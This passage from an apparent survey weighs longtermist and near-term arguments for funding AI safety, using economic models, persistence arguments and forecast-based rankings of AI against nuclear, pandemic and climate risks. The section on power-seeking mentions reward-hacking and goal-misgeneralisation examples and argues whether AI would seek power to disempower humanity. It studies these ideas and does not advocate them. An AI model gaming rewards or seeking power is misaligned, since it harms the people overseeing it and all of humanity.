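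ρ discounts welfare, so it corresponds to δ in the Ramsey rule and should not be compared with a government's overall discount rate. Growiec and Prettner's main value for ρ, 3%, is six times the 0.5% that Freeman and Groom recommend for δ. Without discounting, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value in this model, so the planner would reject any path that ends in certain extinction, however late.

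With η at 1.5, a discount rate (ρ) of 3% and 30% growth, the planner would accept a risky takeover only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. Changing the discount rate hardly affects this limit, which is 0.22% at a rate of 1% and 0.28% at 5%. Lowering η to 1 raises the limit to 45%, because it removes the ceiling that welfare has when η is above 1. With that ceiling, even enormous wealth cannot make up for much risk of death.

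The discount rate matters much more if extinction comes later. With η back at 1.5 and a 1% discount rate, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 613 years after the takeover. That minimum falls to 196 years at 3% and 118 years at 5%.

The discount rate also affects the share of consumption that the planner would give up every year to be safe. Growiec and Prettner set η at 1 for these figures, which lowers them.

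| Growth with AI | Discount rate | To avoid certain extinction in 100 years | To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | almost 100% | 79% |
| 5% | 3% | 58% | 71% |
| 5% | 5% | 11% | 69% |
| 30% | 1% | almost 100% | 98% |
| 30% | 3% | 92% | 87% |
| 30% | 5% | 27% | 81% |

Raising the rate from 1% to 5% cuts the price of avoiding the distant extinction by most of its value, but takes only 10 to 17 percentage points off the price of avoiding the immediate one. Faster growth raises both prices. For extinction after T years, the model's assumptions give

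share given up = 1 − exp(−e^(−ρT) × (ln C₀ + gT + g/ρ))

where C₀ is consumption at the start and g is growth with AI. The factor e^(−ρT) is the discounting. For extinction in 100 years it is 37% at a 1% rate and only 0.7% at 5%. The bracket is the welfare at stake, which rises with growth.

The growth assumption deserves as much scrutiny as the discount rate. Growth of 30% a year for a century would multiply consumption by about ten trillion. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, roughly four-fifths of the welfare at stake comes from that growth, and a fifth from keeping people as well off as they are today. Someone who expects AI to raise growth to 5% would value avoiding extinction in 100 years at 58% of consumption instead of 92%.

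## Can work done now change the far future?

A longtermist who funds AI safety expects the money to lower a risk and the effect to last. Even someone who values a benefit in the year 3026 as much as the same benefit today has to ask whether anything done now will still matter then.

### Fading and cluelessness

An effect disappears when later events cancel it. A government might pass a good law on AI that its successor repeals, or that another government would have passed ten years later anyway. In both cases, people in 3026 live as they would have without the law.

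Cluelessness is the problem that an action's effects may last for centuries while nobody can tell whether they will do more good than harm. In a 2016 paper, Greaves separated simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, such as helping a stranger across the road, the action slightly changes the timing of later events, and so perhaps who is born. There is no more reason to expect a bad result than a good one, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. In a complex case, there are good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. For example, strict safety rules in one country might prevent an accident there or allow a less careful country to take the lead.

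Research on forecasting gives some support to both worries. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, cites studies in which experts' political and economic forecasts often did little better than chance and were less accurate over longer periods. He also notes that in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's data, accuracy declined towards chance but stayed significantly above it. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, so the evidence covers far shorter periods than those longtermists care about.

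Extinction is the easiest case for a longtermist because it is permanent. Greaves and Tarsney think most other attempts to influence the far future look intractable. But even with extinction, a longtermist still has to know which actions today make it less likely.

### How long an effect must last

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is work on existential risk, for which he counts only the benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now. If humanity stays on Earth, those benefits are worth

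p × V × ∫ e^(−rt) dt

where t is the number of years after that point, and the sum stops when the Earth becomes uninhabitable. Here p is the amount by which the $1 million raises the chance that humanity still exists in 1,000 years, and V is the value of civilisation per year, which Tarsney sets at 6 billion healthy years.

The persistence parameter, r, is the yearly rate of events that end the difference. Such an event might be a later catastrophe that would have destroyed humanity anyway, or the rise of another intelligent species that would have taken humanity's place. The term e^(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened after t years. If r is one in 10,000, the difference lasts 10,000 years on average.

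Tarsney deliberately chooses a very low value for p. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on its own survival for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^-14. With this value, work on existential risk does more good than work on public health only if r is below 0.000000012 a year.

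The threshold is much easier to meet if humanity settles other stars, because the population then grows with the volume of space it occupies. In Tarsney's version, settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people per star. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this speed is too high. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he reruns the model assuming that settlers take 1,000 years to fill a planet before moving five light years to the next.

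| Assumptions | Work on existential risk does more good if r is below | How long the difference lasts on average at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 0.000000012 a year | about 80 million years |
| Earth's solar system, with p at 10^-10 and 100 times today's value per year | 0.006 a year | about 170 years |
| Settlement of other stars at a tenth of the speed of light | 0.000135 a year | about 7,400 years |
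| Thorstad's slower settlement | 0.0000145 a year | about 69,000 years |

The thresholds depend heavily on p, and Greaves and MacAskill's guess about AI safety implies a far higher value than Tarsney's. On their figures, spending $1 million lowers this century's risk by one in 100 million. If all of that gain survived the first 1,000 years, the threshold would be 0.006 a year even if the population didn't grow. Allowing for events within those 1,000 years that could wipe out the gain lowers the threshold to about 0.0014 a year, or 13% a century. So on these inputs the longtermist case doesn't require humanity to leave Earth, but it does require the risk to be below the highest published estimates.

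Tarsney thinks we should consider a range of values for r rather than settle on one, because nobody knows the true value and the low values matter most. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is no more than one in a million. Then work on existential risk is 47 times as valuable as public health work, even with his very low value of p.

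However, nearly all the expected benefit in this result comes from unlikely outcomes. Tarsney concludes that the longtermist case is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities. He also suggests thinking in thousands or millions of years instead of billions, and expects reforms of institutions or values to fade faster than gains from preventing extinction.

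His model addresses fading but not most of the problem of cluelessness. It assumes that a person can put a precise number on p. But p is a difference between two probabilities, so it can be negative, and someone who is clueless about an action does not know whether its p is positive or negative.

### Why a high risk can weaken the case

Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If that risk continued, it would be about 0.18% a year, 13 times the threshold in Tarsney's fast-settlement model. People who think humanity is in great danger might have less reason to work for the far future, because most of that future probably won't happen.

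Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, makes this argument with a model that he takes from Ord. Let v be the value of a century that humanity survives, and let r now stand for a constant risk of extinction per century. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20% every century and each century survived is worth v, the expected value of the future is only 4v. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, without changing later risks, adds fv.

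If f is 10%, the risk falls from 20% to 18%, and the chance of surviving this century rises by two percentage points. Surviving it is worth 5v, since humanity then gets this century and four more on average, so the gain is 2% of 5v, or 0.1v. If the risk starts at 2% instead, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is still 0.1v.

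Reducing the risk by a given proportion is therefore worth no more when the risk is higher, and reducing it by a given number of percentage points is worth less. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2%, but 0.05v when it is 20%.

These gains are small only by longtermist standards. If a century contains 10 billion lives, 0.1v is a billion lives. But if the risk stays at 20% per century, surviving this one secures about 50 billion expected lives, roughly six times the number of people alive today. By comparison, Greaves and MacAskill's smallest scenario has 100 trillion. The far future still matters in Thorstad's model, but it is too short to make the present insignificant.

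Thorstad tries several changes that might justify the larger figures. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, the 10% cut is worth 0.5v at a 20% risk. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v, and if it grows with the cube, as it might with rapid space settlement, 60.5v. In all three cases, the cut is worth much more when the risk is low. Thorstad also supposes that the action cuts the risk in every future century by 10%, which seems very optimistic, and finds that this is worth only five-ninths of v.

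### The time of perils

Assuming that the risk falls later makes the most difference. The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth about 1,000v. The two-percentage-point gain is then worth 20v, or 200 times as much as when the risk stays at 20%.

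The table gives the value of the same 10% cut for different lengths of the dangerous period.

| Risk per century afterwards | 1 century of danger | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

Real safety has to follow the dangerous period, and the period also has to be short. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might do better to enjoy the time she has.

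Carl Sagan, the astronomer who named the "time of perils", thought that humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it matures. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce the risk by as much as is needed. Unity would lead each government to count everyone's safety, but the government of a country with 5% of the world's people would then value preventing extinction at most 20 times as much as before. He thinks the required change is much larger.

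Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, they benefit less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so a sensible society spends a growing share of its resources on safety. Risk may therefore rise for a while and then fall towards zero. Thorstad objects that risk in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas the dangers that worry most people come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources well, although each country has a reason to let others pay for global safety.

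Settling space would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against an AI system that had taken control of Earth.

These objections weaken the arguments for the time of perils without showing that the hypothesis is false, and Thorstad himself calls the arguments inconclusive. A longtermist doesn't need to be confident in the hypothesis. Someone who gives a 10% chance to one century of danger followed by a 0.1% risk per century, and a 90% chance to a constant 20% risk per century, should value the 10% cut at about 2.1v. That is about 21 times what the cut would be worth if she were sure the danger would continue. If she gives the time of perils only a 1% chance, the cut is worth about 0.3v.

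### Could AI end the danger?

Thorstad sets aside one argument for the time of perils, that AI might end it, because the argument raises too many questions for a single paper. Bostrom has suggested that AI might do this by, for example, putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. A less drastic possibility is that reliable AI systems help people detect new pathogens, check that countries keep to arms treaties and find faults in dangerous technologies before anyone uses them.

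The features that could make an AI dictatorship permanent could also help AI systems maintain good institutions for far longer than people have so far.

Most of the longtermist value of AI safety depends on how AI affects the other risks to humanity. AI accounts for about 10 of the 17 percentage points in Ord's estimate. If humanity faced the AI danger only once and the other 7 points recurred every century, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point would be worth about 0.14v, compared with 0.06v if the whole risk recurred. If aligned AI also reduced the other risks to a total of 0.1% a century, the same cut would be worth 10v.

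AI that faithfully does what its users want could make other existential risks worse. It would help users who want to build weapons, and rival states with powerful AI might fight more destructive wars. Giving one entity control of everything would avoid such conflicts, but it would make the future depend on that entity's aims. Tarsney points out that people 100 years ago could hardly have imagined most of the existential risks that worry us today, so new technology may bring dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

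### Corrections to the arithmetic

*Three mistakes* applies similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 lives assumes that humanity stays on Earth for another billion years. Thorstad points out that this means surviving ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an average risk per century below about two in a million. Reducing this century's risk only makes humanity more likely to reach the next century, which carries its own risk.

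Thorstad also criticises a study of biosecurity by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for ignoring other dangers. They estimated that spending $250 billion could save a year of life for as little as 13 cents, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years. If the total risk is 20% a century and the programme affects only this century, Thorstad's most favourable estimate is $250 per year of life, compared with his figure of about $100 for global health.

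A longtermist can reply that both corrections assume the danger will continue. If the risk soon falls almost to zero, as the "time of perils" hypothesis holds, preventing a catastrophe this century secures most of the future. Thorstad mentions this reply but largely leaves the hypothesis out of the paper. The corrections are therefore a reason for longtermists to state openly that they assume the risk will fall, but they do not show that the assumption is wrong.

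Thorstad also objects that, even if humanity is safe, future populations may be much smaller than longtermists assume. Longtermists usually estimate how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, while demographers expect the population to peak this century and then decline. Thorstad cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who have a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). They calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

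That figure would remove most of the gap between AI safety and global health, because it is close to the 25 billion future lives at which the two are equally good on Greaves and MacAskill's inputs. In the same volume, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden conclude from population models that wars and famines in the coming decades could reduce the number of future lives by perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would, so extinction may be less of a special case than longtermists think.

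But a projection of low fertility for many centuries is itself a forecast about the far future, and deserves the same suspicion as any other. Some groups have more children than others and may become a larger share of the population. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly even in those groups, and that children often don't keep their parents' views about family size. Still, a 1% chance of 100 trillion future people adds a trillion to the expected number, more than 30 times the projection. For someone who averages over the possibilities, the projection therefore matters less than how confident she is in it.

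### What the catastrophic-risk case has to assume

The catastrophic-risk case requires only that safety work lower the chance of a disaster within decades. It does not depend on whether humanity lasts another million years, whether the time of perils ends, or how many people settle other stars. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to be justified by its benefits to people alive today, and says his arguments do little to challenge such work.

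The difference is clearest when work only postpones a disaster. Suppose that safety research prevents an AI catastrophe in 2035, but a similar one kills everyone in 2065. People alive in 2035 gain up to 30 years of life each, which is a large success for the catastrophic-risk case. In Thorstad's terms, the delay is worth about 0.3v, which is very little to a longtermist who hoped to secure a thousand centuries. It would be worth more to her if people used the time to make the later disaster less likely.

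Cluelessness is also less of a problem for the catastrophic-risk case, but only because that case leaves out the far future. A donor who gives the far future some weight cannot avoid this problem by funding bednets instead. Saving children from malaria also changes who lives in later centuries and what they do, and nobody knows whether those effects are good. The donor can ignore them only if they cancel out or if she has a moral reason not to count them.

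### Could safety work backfire?

Some doubts apply equally to the near-term and long-term cases for AI safety. Tarsney observes that if people are generally bad at changing the world for the better, both near-term and long-term projects are less valuable. Someone who thinks AI safety research is useless therefore has no reason to fund it in either case.

AI safety research could also do harm. Methods that make AI systems follow instructions more reliably also make them more useful to customers, which may bring in more investment and lead developers to build powerful systems sooner. A safety test that misses the real danger could persuade a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

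Thorstad notes that leading researchers on existential risk, including Ord, oppose developing the technology to deflect large asteroids because it could also direct one towards the Earth, which they consider a greater danger than a natural impact. Aschenbrenner thinks that faster economic growth would shorten the time of perils, but Greaves and Tarsney similarly worry that it might also bring advanced AI before governments and companies have values good enough to handle it.

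A small chance of doing harm can cancel much of the benefit. Suppose a research programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of an AI disaster by 0.01 percentage points, a 30% chance of doing nothing, and a 10% chance of raising the risk by 0.03 percentage points because it speeds up development. The expected reduction is 0.003 percentage points, half of what a donor would calculate if they ignored the possible harm. If the chance of harm were 20% and the chance of benefit were still 60%, the expected reduction would be zero.

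A programme that raises the risk on balance is harmful on both views, but a longtermist who thinks the future is enormous should consider it a worse mistake than someone who holds the other view would. High stakes are a reason to avoid careless safety work as well as to fund good work.

Safety research may also go unused, because engineers abandon the kind of system it was designed for or because developers under pressure to compete decline to adopt it. If the danger comes within a few years, work on current systems is more likely to be relevant, but there is little time to put it into practice. If the danger comes in 2060, much of today's technical work may be obsolete, and its main lasting benefit could be the researchers it trained.

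## How does each view rank AI against pandemics, nuclear war and climate change?

Ranking AI against other threats requires three estimates for each threat: the chance that it kills a large share of humanity, the chance that it causes extinction or permanent collapse, and how much extra funding would reduce each chance. The catastrophic-risk case gives most weight to mass death, while the longtermist case gives most weight to extinction or permanent collapse. The two cases can therefore rank nuclear war differently, because it could kill billions but would probably leave survivors able to rebuild.

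### Estimates from 2020 and 2022

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from AI, about 3% from engineered pandemics, and 0.1% each from nuclear war and climate change. He reached the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. For nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley use Ord's 5% estimate of the chance of a full-scale war, which they assume would kill at least 5 billion people.

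On these figures, nuclear war is half as likely as AI to kill billions, but a hundredth as likely to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A longtermist would therefore shift funding from nuclear war towards AI and pandemics.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament covered both kinds of outcome. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how it worked. The 169 participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only specialists. The organisers then merged the groups for another round of debate, and finally showed each merged group the others' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers also rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

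The table gives median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe again means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The specialists differ from row to row. The AI figures come from Rose Hadshar and the institute, the nuclear figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the pathogen figures from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Threat | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Specialists: catastrophe | Specialists: extinction |
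|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 1% |

Hadshar's comparison has no separate figure for climate change, and the five-year limit would exclude most of climate change's harm. The World Health Organization has projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050, counting only a few causes such as heat and malaria. If that rate continued to 2100, the total would be about 18 million.

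### A ranking from the tournament's figures

Both groups rank AI first for extinction risk. The superforecasters' estimate for AI is five times their estimate for nuclear weapons, which they rank second, and 38 times their estimate for engineered pathogens. The specialists, like Ord, rank engineered pathogens second.

Ranking the threats by present deaths takes one more number. Let C be the chance of a catastrophe, E the chance of extinction, and D the number of people killed by a catastrophe that falls short of extinction. With 8 billion people alive,

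expected deaths = E × 8 billion + (C − E) × D

| Expected deaths by 2100 | Superforecasters, D = 1 billion | Superforecasters, D = 2 billion | Specialists, D = 1 billion | Specialists, D = 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48 million | 65 million | 330 million | 420 million |
| Nuclear weapons | 45 million | 84 million | 119 million | 193 million |
| Engineered pathogens | 9 million | 17 million | 100 million | 120 million |

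On the superforecasters' figures, AI ranks above nuclear weapons only if D is between 800 million, the death toll a catastrophe must exceed by definition, and about 1.1 billion. On the specialists' figures, AI ranks higher for any value of D, provided it is the same for both threats.

A nuclear catastrophe may kill more people than an AI catastrophe short of extinction, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Shulman and Thornley cite Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a famine killing 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman's own estimate is lower but still in the billions. If a nuclear catastrophe killed 5.5 billion people and an AI catastrophe short of extinction killed 1 billion, nuclear weapons would rank first even on the specialists' figures, with about 450 million expected deaths.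 But this "nuclear winter" was one of the main things the tournament's participants disagreed about. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause one, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would.

The superforecasters also expected the nuclear danger to come sooner. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1.83% for nuclear weapons and 0.73% for AI. That timing gives the nuclear danger more weight for someone who counts only people alive today. Up to 2050, nuclear weapons rank above AI on the superforecasters' figures, whatever the value of D. AI still ranks first on the specialists' figures if D is the same for both.

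The table understates the importance of pandemics to anyone who counts present deaths, because it leaves out those that kill less than 10% of humanity. Clancy reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a 4% chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, five times their figure for the 10% threshold, and a 3.62% chance of a natural one doing so. If the pandemics between the two thresholds killed 240 million people each, they would add about 14 million expected deaths, though they would matter much less to a longtermist.

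Longtermists care about permanent collapse as well as extinction, so extinction risk alone is not quite the right measure for them. If catastrophes short of extinction were equally likely to lead to permanent collapse whatever their cause, nuclear weapons would be a greater existential risk than AI on the superforecasters' figures once that likelihood exceeded 14%. However, the tournament counted deaths, so its figures leave out a permanent AI-backed dictatorship that took power without killing many people. Ord's estimates include such outcomes, which may partly explain why his figure for AI is so much higher.

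### Newer estimates

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a panel of AI experts and reported the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It described two possible worlds in 2030. In the slow-progress world, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid-progress world it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

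| Median expert, 2026 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% |

If AI progress is rapid, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. So a person who counts only present deaths has a good reason to put AI first if she expects rapid progress. If she expects slow progress, the other threats together account for most of the danger, though AI could still be the largest single one. The AI specialists surveyed in 2022 put the risk from AI at 12%, slightly above even the experts' figure for AI under rapid progress, but the two surveys asked different people.

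In a newer survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters. The specialists put the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought an invasion would roughly double the nuclear risk. Their 5% is not directly comparable with the AI experts' figures, because it includes wars with as few as an eightieth of the deaths that the AI survey required.

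### Nuclear war and climate change as risk factors

A longtermist relying only on Ord's list would spend very little on nuclear war or climate change. The usual reply is that both could make other existential catastrophes more likely, which makes them what Ord calls risk factors. After a nuclear war, frightened governments might rush to build powerful AI or biological weapons. Severe warming could set states against each other over food and migration, and make agreements on AI harder to reach.

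Suppose that a full-scale nuclear war would raise the chance of a later catastrophe from AI or engineered pathogens from 13% to 20%. With a 5% chance of war, this adds 0.35 percentage points of existential risk, more than three times Ord's estimate of the direct risk from nuclear war. If unchecked warming raised all the other risks by a twentieth, it would add about 0.8 points, or eight times his estimate of the direct risk from climate change. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that a longtermist can have good reason to fund work on both threats. Even with these additions, both risks remain far below Ord's 10% for AI.

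The reply is also weaker for a longtermist who expects advanced AI within ten years, because most of the political damage from warming would come too late to affect how governments handle AI. A war over Taiwan could happen soon enough to affect it.

### Threats that overlap

AI can also increase other risks, most clearly the risk of pandemics. In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a lone attacker. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates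 to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a more realistic trial supported that result, the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

On the biology experts' figures, four-fifths of the risk of a human-caused epidemic would then be due to AI. That share counts as AI risk if risks are sorted by cause, and as pandemic risk if they are sorted by outcome. The choice can change the ranking. If a quarter of the superforecasters' 2.13% for AI worked through pathogens, and they had counted it only under AI, moving it would lower AI to 1.6% and raise engineered pathogens from 0.8% to 1.3%. If they had counted it under both, adding the two rows would count the same deaths twice.

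The 2026 panel disagreed about how far AI risk overlaps with other catastrophic risks. Experts who attributed a large share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own.

The link with nuclear war is less clear. Shulman and Thornley mention the view that most nuclear risk comes from future technology that might tempt a country to strike first by letting it destroy another's weapons before they could be used. AI could do this by helping find submarines. But the median participant in the study by Williams and colleagues did not think more detectable submarines would change the risk. Cyberattacks are a more immediate worry. Members of the 2026 panel most often expected a major AI disaster, meaning at least 50 deaths or $100 billion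 in damage, to come from cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure.

The safest course for a donor is to compare projects instead of threats. Better protective equipment helps against a dangerous virus whether or not AI was used to design the virus. Stopping chatbots from giving terrorists laboratory advice helps only where AI is involved, but it may cost far less.

### How far to trust the numbers

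The tournament's short-term questions give some evidence of how reliable its participants are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with results for the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

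This is only a weak reason to suspect that the superforecasters' figures for AI risk are too low, because people who underestimate how fast AI will improve may still be right about whether it will kill anyone. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with views on long-term risk.

Different expectations about the speed of progress explain only part of the gap between the groups. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The specialists' estimate was therefore still six times as high under this assumption. The remaining gap may come from the disagreements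 that Hadshar summarises. Sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Those who were more worried answered that an AI would have many possible methods and might need to succeed only once.

The forecasts may also depend on who agreed to take part. According to the tournament report, as quoted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in such risks. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that deliberately brought together 22 people who disagreed. The worried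 group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

Small probabilities are also hard to state consistently. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee thought tournament participants would be less affected, but nobody had tested this. The surveys of nuclear risk are also inconsistent. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 800 million people by 2050. In 2024, a different group gave only a 1% chance of at least 10 million deaths by 2045, although the smaller disaster should be much more likely. A twofold difference between two risks in these tables is therefore weak evidence that one is greater than the other.

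The ranking of the threats may be more reliable than the estimates. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens, so a person's general pessimism partly cancels out in their ranking. It cancels out much less in the specialists' columns, because AI experts judged AI and nuclear experts judged nuclear weapons.

### Does the argument from power-seeking work?

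Estimates of AI risk depend more on argument than estimates of nuclear risk do, because nuclear weapons already exist and nobody has yet built an AI that could disempower humanity. A leading argument, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that AI systems with many different goals would try to gain power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of this claim have not adequately supported it.

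Thorstad separates three claims about power. The weakest is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue it. The argument for an existential catastrophe depends on the strongest claim, that they would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad compares power to money, which would help him with many of his aims. He still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

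Defenders reply that AI systems may lack such scruples because developers cannot specify exactly what they want. For example, an agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Training can also produce goals that go wrong in new settings. One agent trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts that such failures will continue, but points out that many of the examples involve very simple systems and that language models are much better at interpreting what people mean. When he asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

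The chatbot's reply is weak evidence because it shows only that the system can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes one, not how a more capable system would act during a long, unsupervised task. Some researchers have also tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour keeping options open, but Thorstad argues that these theorems do not establish the strongest claim either. If he is right, the argument is incomplete, but AI could still be dangerous. The objection also does not address the risk that people will use obedient AI to build weapons or seize power.

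An estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, cited by Hadshar, shows how much the objection could change the ranking. He gave a 65% chance that building powerful AI agents becomes feasible by 2070, 80% that there are strong incentives to build them, 40% that avoiding harmful power-seeking is much harder than building systems that merely look safe, and 65% that some systems then seek power in very damaging ways. These multiply to about 14%, and the remaining steps bring the chance of existential catastrophe down to 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

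If Thorstad persuades a reader to divide both the 40% and the 65% by four, Carlsmith's 5% falls to about 0.3%, close to the superforecasters' figure for AI extinction. AI would still rank above nuclear war as an existential risk, on either the superforecasters' 0.074% or Ord's 0.1%. But it would rank well below engineered pandemics if the reader accepted Ord's 3% or the biology specialists' 1%.

### What more money would buy

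The size of a risk matters to a donor only if money can reduce it. Williams and colleagues asked specialists and superforecasters about a crisis communications network, a secure link between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. The median specialist thought that $500 million spent on getting the network adopted would raise the chance of adoption from 15% to 25%, and that the network would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by a quarter. Together, these estimates imply that the money would remove 2.5% of the risk in expectation. The superforecasters' answers imply 1.2%. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk, which implies 0.5% for $500 million.

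The table applies these percentages to the tournament's figures for 2100, with D at 1 billion.

| What $500 million buys | Superforecasters: present lives | Superforecasters: cut in extinction risk | Specialists: present lives | Specialists: cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear communications network | 540,000 | 0.0009 pp | 3.0 million | 0.014 pp |
| AI safety | 240,000 | 0.0019 pp | 1.7 million | 0.015 pp |

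Using either group's forecasts, the nuclear project ranks first for saving present lives. For preventing extinction, AI safety ranks first using the superforecasters' forecasts, and the two are practically level using the specialists'. The comparison probably favours the nuclear project too much, because the table applies forecasts about the network to the whole century when they run only to 2045. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI is also a guess. Even so, AI poses more than five times the extinction risk of nuclear weapons by the specialists' figures, and a moderate difference in what money can achieve is enough to offset that difference in risk.

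How much others already spend matters for the same reason. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 extra researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on catastrophic risks. AI received the largest share in every case except one. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear weapons. Hadshar suggests that they may have thought AI was underfunded at the time, even though they considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe.

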